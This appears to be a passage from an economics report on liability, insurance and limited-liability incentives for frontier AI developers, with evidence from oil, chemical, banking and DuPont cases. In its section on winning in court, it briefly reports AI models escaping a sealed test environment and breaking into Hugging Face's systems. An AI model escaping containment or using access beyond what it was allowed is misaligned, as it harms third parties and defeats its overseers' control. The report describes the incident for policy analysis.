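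The $1 billion threshold applies only to government action, and a developer could still owe damages for harm below or above it. Some readers found it odd that a model capable of causing $999 million of damage would fall below the threshold. Blocking a release works even when a firm has no money to pay damages, whereas liability does not. However, evaluators have to recognise the danger in advance.

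The Trump administration preferred existing liability laws to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thought the existing laws would work better. On October 9 the president's new AI task force warned companies to disclose security incidents immediately and repair any harm. Legal experts told Eastland that the existing laws may be too weak. Courts have few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on whether the developer or the user should pay when an AI agent does damage.

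This approach doesn't cap liability, but developers would not necessarily bear the whole loss. Where courts apply a negligence rule, even a rich and careful developer has reason to operate on too large a scale, like the taxi drivers in Shavell's example.

In September, Senate negotiators led by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were drafting a bill that would give developers a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also let the government block unsafe models and let developers challenge its decisions in court. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a push by senators of both parties for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's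 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

The Senate negotiators' draft would also override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, it could rule out both an immunity like the one in Illinois and the kind of strict liability Tsalidis proposes. If courts then treated the new duty as a form of negligence, only the power to block models would limit the industry's scale.

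## Evidence from other industries on limited liability and risk-taking

The theory predicts that firms take more risk when they would pay less for an accident. Researchers have tested this in industries where the law changed what some firms stood to lose, including oil drilling, chemicals and nineteenth-century banking. Nearly all the results fit the prediction. But most of the studies measure how careful firms are or which firms stay in business, and there is much less evidence about the scale of their hazardous operations.

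### Small firms in dangerous industries

Some workplace hazards cause diseases that appear only decades after exposure. A large company that expects claims for these diseases can hand the dangerous work to a small, separate company, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in the United States, where changes in liability rules in the early 1970s exposed companies to more of these claims. Using a regression analysis of small-firm entry between 1967 and 1980, they linked the new rules to substantial changes in how many small corporations entered risky industries.

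The study measures which firms enter an industry. It doesn't show that the new firms had more accidents, or that large companies had created them to avoid paying damages. Small firms might have multiplied for ordinary commercial reasons. For example, if liability costs rise faster than output, small plants become cheaper to run per unit than large ones, even when every firm can pay its debts.

*Accidents Waiting to Happen* supports only part of the argument. It compares accidental releases of pollution across American states that adopted strict liability for polluters at different times. Its estimates show that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that pollution itself affects which states adopt the rule. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

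Better evidence about small firms comes from Texas. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied oil and gas operators before and after a 2001 law made them guarantee that they could pay for environmental damage. Before the law, many operators had little to lose. In Boomhower's data, a fifth of them had annual revenue below about $27,000. Plugging a single well at the end of its life can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026). An operator that went bankrupt could abandon its wells and leave the state to deal with them.

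The law required operators to buy a bond or similar private cover for damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based the premium on an operator's finances and safety record, as the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains. Starting in March 2002, each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators that had to comply early were much like those that had to comply later. Boomhower could therefore separate the bond's effect on output from that of oil prices, which changed for everyone at once.

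The table shows the percentage of operators that left the industry in each year, counting from March.

| Size of operator | 2001 | 2002 (first year of the rule) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The rule drove out small operators and had almost no effect on the largest. Some of the operators that left in 2002 would probably have left soon anyway, since unusually few did in 2003.

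Operators that stayed in the industry also cut production. Once the rule applied to them, the smallest 80 per cent of operators produced about 5 per cent less oil and gas, whereas renewing a licence in other years had no measurable effect on output. The number of wells abandoned by operators leaving the industry fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules declined among small operators but not large ones, partly because practices improved and partly because the operators with the worst records left.

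Boomhower's study covers scale, care and who stays in the industry. Its evidence on scale is modest, because most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was expensive to extract and may have cost society more than it was worth.

A few of the firms that left may have been worth keeping, because a bond costs an operator more than the expected damage. The insurer also has to charge for assessing the operator, and some operators can get cover only by depositing cash.

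### Care at chemical plants and petrol stations

A large company can limit its losses by putting a plant in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary cannot pay for an accident, the parent company normally owes nothing more. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a court ruling that strengthened this protection for some parents but not others.

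The Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. American courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In states with about half the country's plants, a parent could be liable simply because it controlled the subsidiary or had the power to do so. Elsewhere, it was usually liable only if it had abused the corporate form, for instance through fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. Parents of plants in the first group of states gained protection, while little changed for the rest.

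Akey and Appel followed the plants of 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, comparing plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Where parents had gained liability protection, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to other plants. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, so a local economic boom is unlikely to explain the result. There was also no clear change in air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups seldom cover. The increase came from subsidiaries with below-average credit scores, which were the most likely to leave a bill unpaid.

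The study measures care more directly than scale. Plants that gained protection became about 15 to 17 per cent less likely to change their production processes to reduce pollution, for instance by modifying equipment. Output and employment barely changed, which Akey and Appel suggest is because the costs of preventing and cleaning up ground pollution are often fixed. If so, producing more hardly adds to the expected loss, and premise 2 fails. The comparison follows each plant over time, so it provides little evidence on whether companies built new plants.

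The ruling also seems to have affected how companies arranged their finances. The share of subsidiaries with high-risk credit scores, normally about 4 per cent, rose by about a percentage point. Parents may have been leaving less money in their subsidiaries, much as Che and Spier's taxi owners did with their companies. Investors apparently expected parents to benefit. Share prices of the parents most exposed to the ruling rose by about 1 per cent relative to others around the time of the court hearing, but did not move when the decision came out.

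The direction of the effect on pollution is more certain than its size. Plants report their own emissions, and nearly 85 per cent of the entries show no ground pollution, so a minority of plants accounts for all of the measured pollution. Other federal waste rules also stayed in force, so a similar change in liability might have a larger effect where no regulator limits what a firm can do.

Owners of underground fuel tanks went from paying a price for coverage that was unrelated to their own risk to paying one that depended on it. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* explains that most of these tanks are at petrol stations and that the most common serious leaks come from corrosion. More than 30 American states run funds that help pay for cleaning up leaks. These funds rarely charge owners according to how likely their tanks are to leak, whereas private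 insurers commonly do.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, examined 14 years of records from individual sites, including sites in a state that had closed its fund and left owners to buy private insurance. In the working-paper version, they estimated that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent, preventing over 3,000 leaks in eight years, with a benefit of more than $400 million, or roughly $130,000 per leak prevented. Owners had closed or replaced their worst tanks before those tanks leaked. This is mainly evidence about care, though an owner who closes a tank without replacing it also reduces scale.

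In both systems, someone other than the owner paid for most of the damage, so the improvement came from how insurers set premiums. However, the estimate comes from one state, and its size may partly reflect differences in reporting. An owner whose premium could rise has less reason to report a small leak than one who expects the state to pay for the cleanup.

### Laboratory experiments

Experiments let researchers set the firm's assets and the harm. In *Relative performance of liability rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2014) had participants act as firms that could spend money to make an accident less likely. The accident would hurt third parties, whom the firm could not always compensate. The experiment compared safety spending with the best level for society under strict liability, negligence and no liability.

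Both liability rules led to more care than no liability, and they worked equally well. But liability made much less difference than the theory predicted, because participants spent a good deal on safety even when they would owe nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues reported that spending on safety did not depend on how much of the damage a firm could pay. The theory for this experiment predicted the same thing, so the result is not evidence against the judgment-proof problem.

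Insolvency did matter in a later experiment, reported in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules* by Jacob, Lambert and Garcia. Pairs of firms jointly caused a harm and could spend money to reduce it. Firms that could not pay for their share of the harm spent too little. This fits the earlier result that a firm gains nothing by limiting the damage from an accident that will bankrupt it anyway.

Both experiments measure care and keep scale fixed. They are good at showing whether people respond to an incentive, but less good at showing how strongly a company would. The sums are small, and a manager who answers to shareholders and never meets the victims may worry less about hurting someone than a participant does.

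### Bankers with more or less to lose

While the studies of oil, chemicals and fuel tanks examine changes in what a company would lose, *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) examines what managers would lose personally. It covers New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when a banker's own wealth was at risk if his bank failed. Married women's property laws protected a wife's assets from her husband's creditors, so a banker who married after such a law had less to lose than one who married before it.

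"For Richer, for Poorer: Bankers' Liability and Bank Risk in New England ..." studies marital property laws that limited the liability of newly married bankers by protecting their wives' assets from creditors. Banks whose managers married after such a law borrowed more relative to their capital, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to admit losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. These findings cover both how much the banks lent and how carefully, since borrowing more lets a bank make more loans from the same capital, and a careful banker would refuse some of the risky or fraudulent loans.

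Men who married later may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the laws, such as being younger. However, Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among bankers whose wives came from relatively wealthy families. The laws protected these men most, and a difference in age alone would not produce that pattern.

The study also tests an argument for limited liability, that cautious bankers might refuse to fund useful but risky investments. Koudijs and colleagues examined which of about 1,000 manufacturers in the 1870 census had adopted steam power, then an expensive technology. Firms were more likely to use steam in counties with more banking capital, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents there had married before or after a law was passed. Total investment by firms in a county did not rise either. At least in this case, the extra risk produced no visible benefit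 for other businesses that might have offset the depositors' losses.

### Penalties that arrive decades later

Even a rich firm may expect to pay little for harm that victims would need decades to trace and prove. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, studied such a case using internal documents from the chemical company DuPont. From 1951 to 2013, DuPont released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, into the air, soil and water around a plant in West Virginia.

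In 1984 DuPont staff found PFOA in local drinking water. The company already knew that the chemical was toxic, did not break down and built up in human blood. That May, executives considered whether to stop using it, install equipment to reduce emissions, or continue as before. They chose to continue, and the company later more than doubled its production.

Shapira and Zingales worked out what each option would have cost in 1984 money. An incinerator for the waste would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in all. They put the harm at $369 million, counting only six diseases among the 70,000 people living nearest. DuPont eventually paid more than $1.1 billion in fines, settlements and related health costs, but it paid most of this in 2005 and 2017. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, the total was worth only about $100 million when the executives met.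 The largest settlement, $670 million in 2017, was worth about $31 million.

An incinerator costing about $19 million was a good investment for DuPont only if the chance of having to pay the $100 million in penalties was above 19 per cent. At a 19 per cent chance, DuPont's expected penalties were about 5 per cent of the harm, and even if it had been certain to pay, it would have borne only about 27 per cent. Because the incinerator cost so little compared with the harm, bearing a small share of the loss would have been enough to justify building it.

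Nobody knows what probability the executives had in mind. Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19 per cent, because the victims won only after several lucky events. Their lawyer had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for in DuPont's files. Managers had written frank emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent settlement money on an unusually large health study. If these four events were independent and each had a 50 per cent chance, the chance of all four was about 6 per cent.

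That calculation probably understates the danger to DuPont, since it covers only the way the victims won. Another lawyer, a regulator or a former employee might have exposed the company another way. The calculation of what DuPont stood to lose also leaves out damage to its reputation. The documents show that the executives took the legal threat seriously, with people inside the company calling PFOA its "number one legal issue".

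By these figures, DuPont's main error was taking too little care. Continuing to use PFOA earned profits worth about $1.1 billion, more than the estimated harm, so production with an incinerator could have been worthwhile for society. But the harm estimate leaves out environmental damage and people who lived further away, so it can't be used to determine how much DuPont should have produced. The case shows that a large, respected company can profit from harming people, but we can't infer how often from a single case that became famous because it went so badly.

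The case also suggests why harsher penalties may not be enough. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of PFOA, and the executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". A larger expected penalty would only have given them more reason to delay the study.

### From frequent accidents to rare catastrophes

The findings of these studies are more consistent on how much care firms take than on how much they produce. Small Texas operators produced less when they had to guarantee payment for damage, but chemical plants did not produce more when their parent companies gained protection from liability. A likely reason is that an operator can avoid future plugging costs by having fewer wells, while a chemical plant's clean-up bill depends less on its current output.

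The harms are also small compared with the $50 billion accident in the worked example, which affects how firms respond to a change in the law. Suppose a parent company has $1 billion and its subsidiary has $10 million. For a $43 million clean-up, protecting the parent from liability reduces the share of the harm the firm bears from 1 to about 0.23, a large change in incentives. For a $50 billion accident, the same protection reduces the share from 0.02 to 0.0002, and the firm in the worked example would build 9.999 units instead of 9.9. It would build almost twice the best amount under either rule, but a researcher who saw only the small difference between them could wrongly conclude that liability hardly matters to such firms.

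The remedy that worked in Texas moved production from firms that could not pay for their damage to larger firms that could. It may fail when an accident would cost more than any company owns, because there may be no firm able to cover the damage and take over the work.

Insurance is also harder to copy. Fuel tanks in the United States develop about 6,300 new leaks each year, according to an Environmental Protection Agency estimate, so insurers have plenty of evidence about which tanks are dangerous. For an accident that has never happened, insurers would have to rely on engineering studies, near misses and guesswork.

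Researchers would also find it hard to check whether a rule was working. If it reduced the yearly chance of a catastrophe at each plant by a fifth, from 0.9 to 0.72 per cent, they would need about 39,000 plant-years of experience under each rule to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A group of plants the size of America's fleet of 95 large reactors would take about 400 years to supply that. Researchers therefore have to study warning signs, such as rule violations and minor leaks. These can mislead, because a firm that has few small accidents may still do too little to prevent the ones that would bankrupt it.

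Catastrophes are in some ways easier to deter than pollution like DuPont's. DuPont avoided paying for decades because the harm was slow and hard to trace, whereas the source of a sudden disaster might be obvious within days. Executives might also fear for their own lives or careers, which DuPont's executives had little reason to do over a chemical in other people's drinking water.

The New England banks are probably the closest of these cases to a catastrophe, because the depression struck many banks at once. Managers who had more to lose had run safer banks before it began. But they knew from earlier banking panics what to guard against, while a firm working with an unprecedented technology may not know this.

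## How much of a catastrophic loss a frontier AI developer would bear

No frontier AI developer has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can measure what share of one it would bear. A rough estimate is still possible, because a developer can lose money in only a few ways. Courts may order it to pay damages, customers may leave, and the disaster may hurt its own staff and property. In symbols,

s = P × (A + I)/H + R/H.

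P is the chance that courts hold the developer liable, A is the assets victims could collect, I is the developer's insurance, H is the harm, and R is everything else the developer expects to lose. The fraction (A + I)/H cannot exceed 1, since nobody owes more than the harm. Insurance counts only if the premium depends on how dangerous the developer is.

Suppose a disaster does $5 trillion of harm, the developer has a 50 per cent chance of being liable, and victims could collect $400 billion from it and its insurers. That is 8 per cent of the harm, so the expected payout is 4 per cent. In the worked example, a firm that bears 4 per cent of the harm would build 9.8 units when 5 would be best.

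The answer depends heavily on the size of the disaster. The table keeps the 50 per cent chance of liability and leaves out R.

| Harm | Share borne with $400 billion collectable | Share borne with $250 billion collectable |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 50% | 50% |
| $500 billion | 40% | 25% |
| $5 trillion | 4% | 2.5% |
| $50 trillion | 0.4% | 0.25% |

In the first row, the developer could pay for all the harm, and its share is lower only because it might not be held liable. In the last two rows, it would run out of money long before it had paid for the harm.

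### What victims could collect

Frontier developers look rich enough to pay far more than $400 billion. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and closed that day worth about $1.75 trillion (The Straits Times, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Its shares closed at $91.88 on December 4 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*, 2026), implying a value of about $1.65 trillion. OpenAI's reported value in November was $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

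A company's market value is what investors would pay for its future profits, but victims can take only what the company owns, not its shareholders' other money. The company could sell new shares to pay them, but only at the price investors would offer after the disaster, and few people would buy shares if the money went to victims.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's prospectus, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In early December, the company was worth about 25 times its annual revenue at that pace. Most of its value therefore consists of profits that Anthropic has yet to earn and might never earn if customers left or the government shut down its models. On December 4, the share price rose by 11 per cent, adding about $160 billion to the company's value without any comparable change in what it owned.

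Cash is easier to collect, and Mowshowitz counts $131 billion of it at Anthropic in October. The share sale and a private placement then raised about $119.5 billion before expenses, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Some of that was to go to existing shareholders selling their own shares, so the total of about $250 billion is a high estimate of the cash Anthropic now holds, and the $400 billion in the example is generous.

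*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised to spend about $750 billion on computing, and that some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand for its models. The company warned investors that missing certain payments could put it in default on other agreements and make its debts fall due early. If a disaster happened in two years, Anthropic might already have spent much of its cash on renting computers, and its lenders and suppliers would compete with victims for the rest.

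Victims could also try to sell the developer's models, but a major lawsuit takes years, and the models would probably lose much of their value in that time. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks. A government might also forbid the sale after a disaster.

A company with other large businesses, such as Google's parent Alphabet, could pay more of the damages, because income from those businesses might continue after a catastrophe. But victims might not be able to reach that income if a separate subsidiary had built the model. The *Bestfoods* ruling, for example, limited when parent companies are liable for pollution from their subsidiaries' chemical plants.

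### Insurance cover and exclusions

Insurance would cover almost none of a loss this large. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks at up to $300 million, or 0.006 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. The Financial Times reported that figure in October 2025, but Semafor notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about the amount and that $300 million was the highest they gave.

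Even ordinary lawsuits can cost more than that. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not cover the whole sum. Josephine Wolff wrote in Tufts Now that it was unclear how much the company itself would pay.

Anthropic told investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It also warned that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", to cover (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned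 by the companies they insure. A captive sets aside its owner's money, so it increases the total that victims could collect only if it buys cover from other insurers.

Insurers are also preparing to stop covering AI damage for businesses that use AI. By April 2026, state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies, according to a report in The Information cited by CSIS. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an unproven allegation of AI use could be enough to exclude a claim. In July, the company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

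The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy. Of the 112 combinations, 90 were excluded, 9 had limited cover and 13 had cover available. Businesses can still insure against injuries and property damage from faulty AI, privacy breaches, and discrimination by hiring software. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Some of the exclusions may never take effect. The insurer AIG, for example, has permission to use one but says it has no current plans to.

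Insurers worry mainly that they can't tell safe customers from dangerous ones, because they can't see how customers use AI, and that one fault in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers can't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

Excluding AI from customers' insurance could raise or lower the share of a catastrophic loss that a developer bears. An uninsured customer has less money to compensate the people it hurts, so victims bear more of the loss. But a customer who knows it is uninsured has reason to demand safer models or buy fewer of them, so a developer would lose sales if its models were dangerous. CSIS expects the exclusions to slow the adoption of AI, which suggests that this effect on sales could be large.

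### Winning in court

The assumed 50 per cent chance of liability may be too high. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains what a victim would have to prove in an American court.

Usually the victim must show that the developer was negligent, and with so few precedents it is hard to predict whether a court would agree. A court could instead apply strict liability by deciding that building such models is abnormally dangerous. But courts seldom extend the category of abnormally dangerous activities, and they rarely apply it to an object that has left its maker's control. Most of the few courts that have considered whether software is a product have decided it is not, which would keep it outside the stricter parts of product liability law.

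The victim must then trace the harm to a particular developer's model. If a thief uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Investigators would try much harder after a catastrophe, and sometimes the developer admits its model was responsible. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its models when they escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged its models' role five days after Hugging Face reported the break-in.

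Van der Merwe and colleagues had imagined a similar accident two years earlier, in which a computer worm escapes from a developer's tests, and thought the developer could plausibly be liable under existing law. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing to strengthen the community's defences. Although OpenAI had been identified as the culprit, it had not agreed by the time CSIS published its report in September. A court might not have awarded much either, because the models hadn't touched any customer data.

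If a criminal or terrorist misused the model, the developer could argue that only that person was responsible. This argument usually fails if the developer could have foreseen the misuse. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its most capable models could help people seeking dangerous weapons, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). A victim's lawyer could quote that warning in court. But some courts have protected gun makers even when the misuse was foreseeable, so the result may vary by state.

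If a victim had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding on each of these three points, and the chances were independent, the chance of succeeding on all three would be about 51 per cent. If the chance on each were 50 per cent, that chance would fall to 12.5 per cent, and the developer's share of the $5 trillion loss would fall from 4 to 1 per cent.

Victims can't recover some losses even when they can prove all this. The duty of care mainly protects people's bodies and property. American courts generally reject negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as the sales a shop loses when a cyberattack stops card payments. Claiming damages for harm to an election is even harder. Judges also sometimes limit a company's liability because they think enormous damages would be unfair.

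For the largest disasters, rules about which losses count make little difference to what the developer pays. If a court ignored half of a $5 trillion loss, the remaining $2.5 trillion would still be far more than the developer's $400 billion, so the developer would pay the same amount. In a $300 billion disaster, ignoring half of the loss would halve the payment.

Contracts pass some of the loss to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to whatever that customer paid in the previous twelve months. A company that had paid $200,000 and lost $50 million could recover at most $200,000. CSIS reports that even large companies accept such terms, because only a few suppliers sell frontier models. The main exception is intellectual property claims against customers, which developers promise to cover. The limits don't apply to third parties, who never signed the contract.

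### Losing customers, or the whole company

A company's owners can also lose the part of its market value that victims can't collect. Suppose a developer is worth $1.65 trillion, of which victims could collect $400 billion, and the $5 trillion disaster would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying the other $1.25 trillion. That adds an expected loss of $625 billion, or 12.5 per cent of the harm, and raises s from 4 to 16.5 per cent. If the disaster were certain to wipe out the company, s would be 33 per cent, the most its owners could lose. In the worked example, a firm with that s would still build 8.35 units.

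If a smaller disaster, causing $500 billion of harm, were certain to ruin the same company, its owners would lose more than three times that amount. Fear of ruin might then make them careful enough, or even too careful. The argument that AI developers overinvest is therefore strongest for disasters that would cost much more than the company is worth, and for those the company expects to survive.

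It is hard to say how likely a catastrophe would be to ruin the developer responsible. Anthropic's customers can cut their spending fairly quickly, as Mills notes, and the company gets much of its revenue from a small number of them. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company told investors a serious accident with any developer's frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. But customers who rely on frontier models have few alternatives. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion less than four months after its models broke into Hugging Face, although that incident did little damage and can't show how customers would react to a catastrophe.

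The people who run the company would also be among the victims of the worst disasters. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. He and his colleagues would then lose everything, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their lives would still be a minute fraction of the total loss.

Anthropic's prospectus contains 69,800 words about risks, but Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that it contains little about the risks to people other than investors. Securities law requires a company to tell investors what could hurt their investment, so even a long list of risks mostly describes the part of the loss that the owners would bear.

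### Why developers sometimes hold back

With shares this small, the theory predicts that developers will take too little care to prevent the largest disasters. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risks, and finds little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work. Yet developers sometimes give up sales for safety.

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put its Claude Mythos Preview model on general sale, and gave access only to organisations it had vetted, through Project Glasswing. The model could find software flaws far faster than any person, and had already found thousands of previously unknown ones in widely used operating systems and browsers. The company had also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had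 ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Profit could explain Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos. Criminals with the model might have done billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic is rich enough to pay for harm on that scale, and the first row of the table suggests it might expect to bear about half of the loss. Withholding a model can also advertise it. Critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or making its products sound impressive by calling them dangerous, according to Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

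Anthropic also has a reputation to protect. Ortutay notes that it presents itself to business customers as the responsible AI company, so a careless release might harm it more than it would harm a rival. A company concerned mainly with its reputation would put more effort into precautions that outsiders can see, such as a restricted release, than into internal safety work.

A sincere mission would make the company count losses it doesn't bear. If a developer bears a share s of the loss and gives outsiders' losses a weight m between 0 and 1, it behaves as though its share were s + m(1 − s). If s is 4 per cent and m is one half, that comes to 52 per cent, and the firm in the worked example would build 7.4 units instead of 9.8. But a mission can also lead the company to expand, if it believes the world is safer with it in the lead.

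Anthropic's legal structure gives its mission some force. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally choose most of the directors. Mowshowitz is sceptical of this safeguard because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and because he thinks its members are suited to running a company well but not to judging AI safety.

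Anthropic has also told investors that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model that needs more testing, even though this could hurt its competitive position. But it won't slow down alone. In June it suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that developers elsewhere agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. A company devoted to its mission might set that condition because it thought stopping alone would achieve nothing, but so might a company devoted to profit, since supporting a slowdown that may never happen costs it no money.

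All three motives could have led Anthropic to restrict Mythos, so that decision can't show how much weight the company gives to outsiders' losses. It would be better evidence if a developer kept a profitable model off the market after rivals had released equally dangerous ones, or paid for precautions against disasters so large that it would go bankrupt with or without them. Safety spending that customers and regulators never heard about would also be informative, but outsiders would need the company's internal records to find it.

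## Safety costs and liabilities shared among firms

So far, each firm has paid for its own safety work and its own accidents. Sharing the burden of safety can mean pooling research, making safety cheaper for every firm, or making each firm help pay for its rivals' accidents. These measures have different effects on care and scale.

### Research that every firm can use

A reliable test for whether an AI model is deceiving its users would help every developer. Economists call such knowledge a public good because one firm's use of it doesn't leave less for others, and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Friedman (2025) points out in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that competitors can easily copy tools for detecting and restraining dangerous AI behaviour, so a firm that develops these tools may earn little from them.

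Suppose an industry has four firms like the one in the worked example, each with s = 0.2. A research project that would cut each firm's expected loss by $50 million is worth $200 million to society. Each firm would save a fifth of its $50 million reduction, or $10 million, for a total of $40 million across the four firms.

| Cost of the project | Would one firm pay for it alone? | Would four firms pay for it together? | Is it worthwhile for society? |
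|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $15 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| $60 million | No | No | Yes |

Even acting together, the firms turn down the $60 million project because they bear only a fifth of the losses it would prevent. They would pay for it only if their share of the losses, s, were above 0.3, or if the government contributed.

The $15 million project may also go unfunded, although the firms would gain from pooling their money. If two firms split the cost, each pays $7.5 million and saves $10 million, while the other two save $10 million and pay nothing. Every firm would prefer not to pay, so each may wait for the others to do so.

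American car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on features such as how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that insurers have a strong incentive to judge risks accurately because they pay the claims, and nearly every state requires drivers to carry liability insurance. AI developers bear much less of the largest losses, so they have less reason to set up a similar institute.

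### When cheaper safety makes firms expand

Safety research makes each unit of a hazardous activity less dangerous, so a firm may respond by doing more of it. In the four-firm example, this response is small. If the research makes every unit a ninth less dangerous, each firm builds 9.11 units instead of 9, and the extra building offsets about $5 million of the $50 million reduction in its expected loss.

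The response can be much larger if the technology is so dangerous that the firm holds back mainly for fear of accidents. The table compares two safety improvements for a firm with s = 0.2. One halves the danger from the technology in the worked example, and the other reduces the danger from a far more dangerous technology by a quarter.

| Expected loss per unit ($ million) | Units built | Total expected loss ($ million) | Welfare ($ million) |
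|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9 | 450 | 45 |
| 25 after the improvement | 9.5 | 237.5 | 261 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | −620 |
| 300 after the improvement | 4 | 1,200 | −880 |

The firm built only 2 units when it expected to pay $80 million for each. After the second improvement, it expects to pay $60 million for each and builds 4, although society would be better off with none. With these profits, a small safety improvement raises the total expected loss if the firm was building fewer than 5 units, half of what it would build if accidents cost it nothing.

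Welfare can rise even when the total expected loss rises. A firm that bore the whole loss would build 2 units if each carried an expected loss of $80 million, and 5 units if research reduced that to $50 million. Its total expected loss would rise from $160 million to $250 million, but welfare would rise from $20 million to $125 million. Safety research is most likely to reduce welfare when the technology is very dangerous and the firm bears only part of the loss.

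Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the related question of how cheaper computing power affects safety. In their model, developers compete for a prize. Each divides the computing power it buys between performance, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The *safety tax* is the extra cost of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Its size depends on whether better performance makes a system harder to keep safe.

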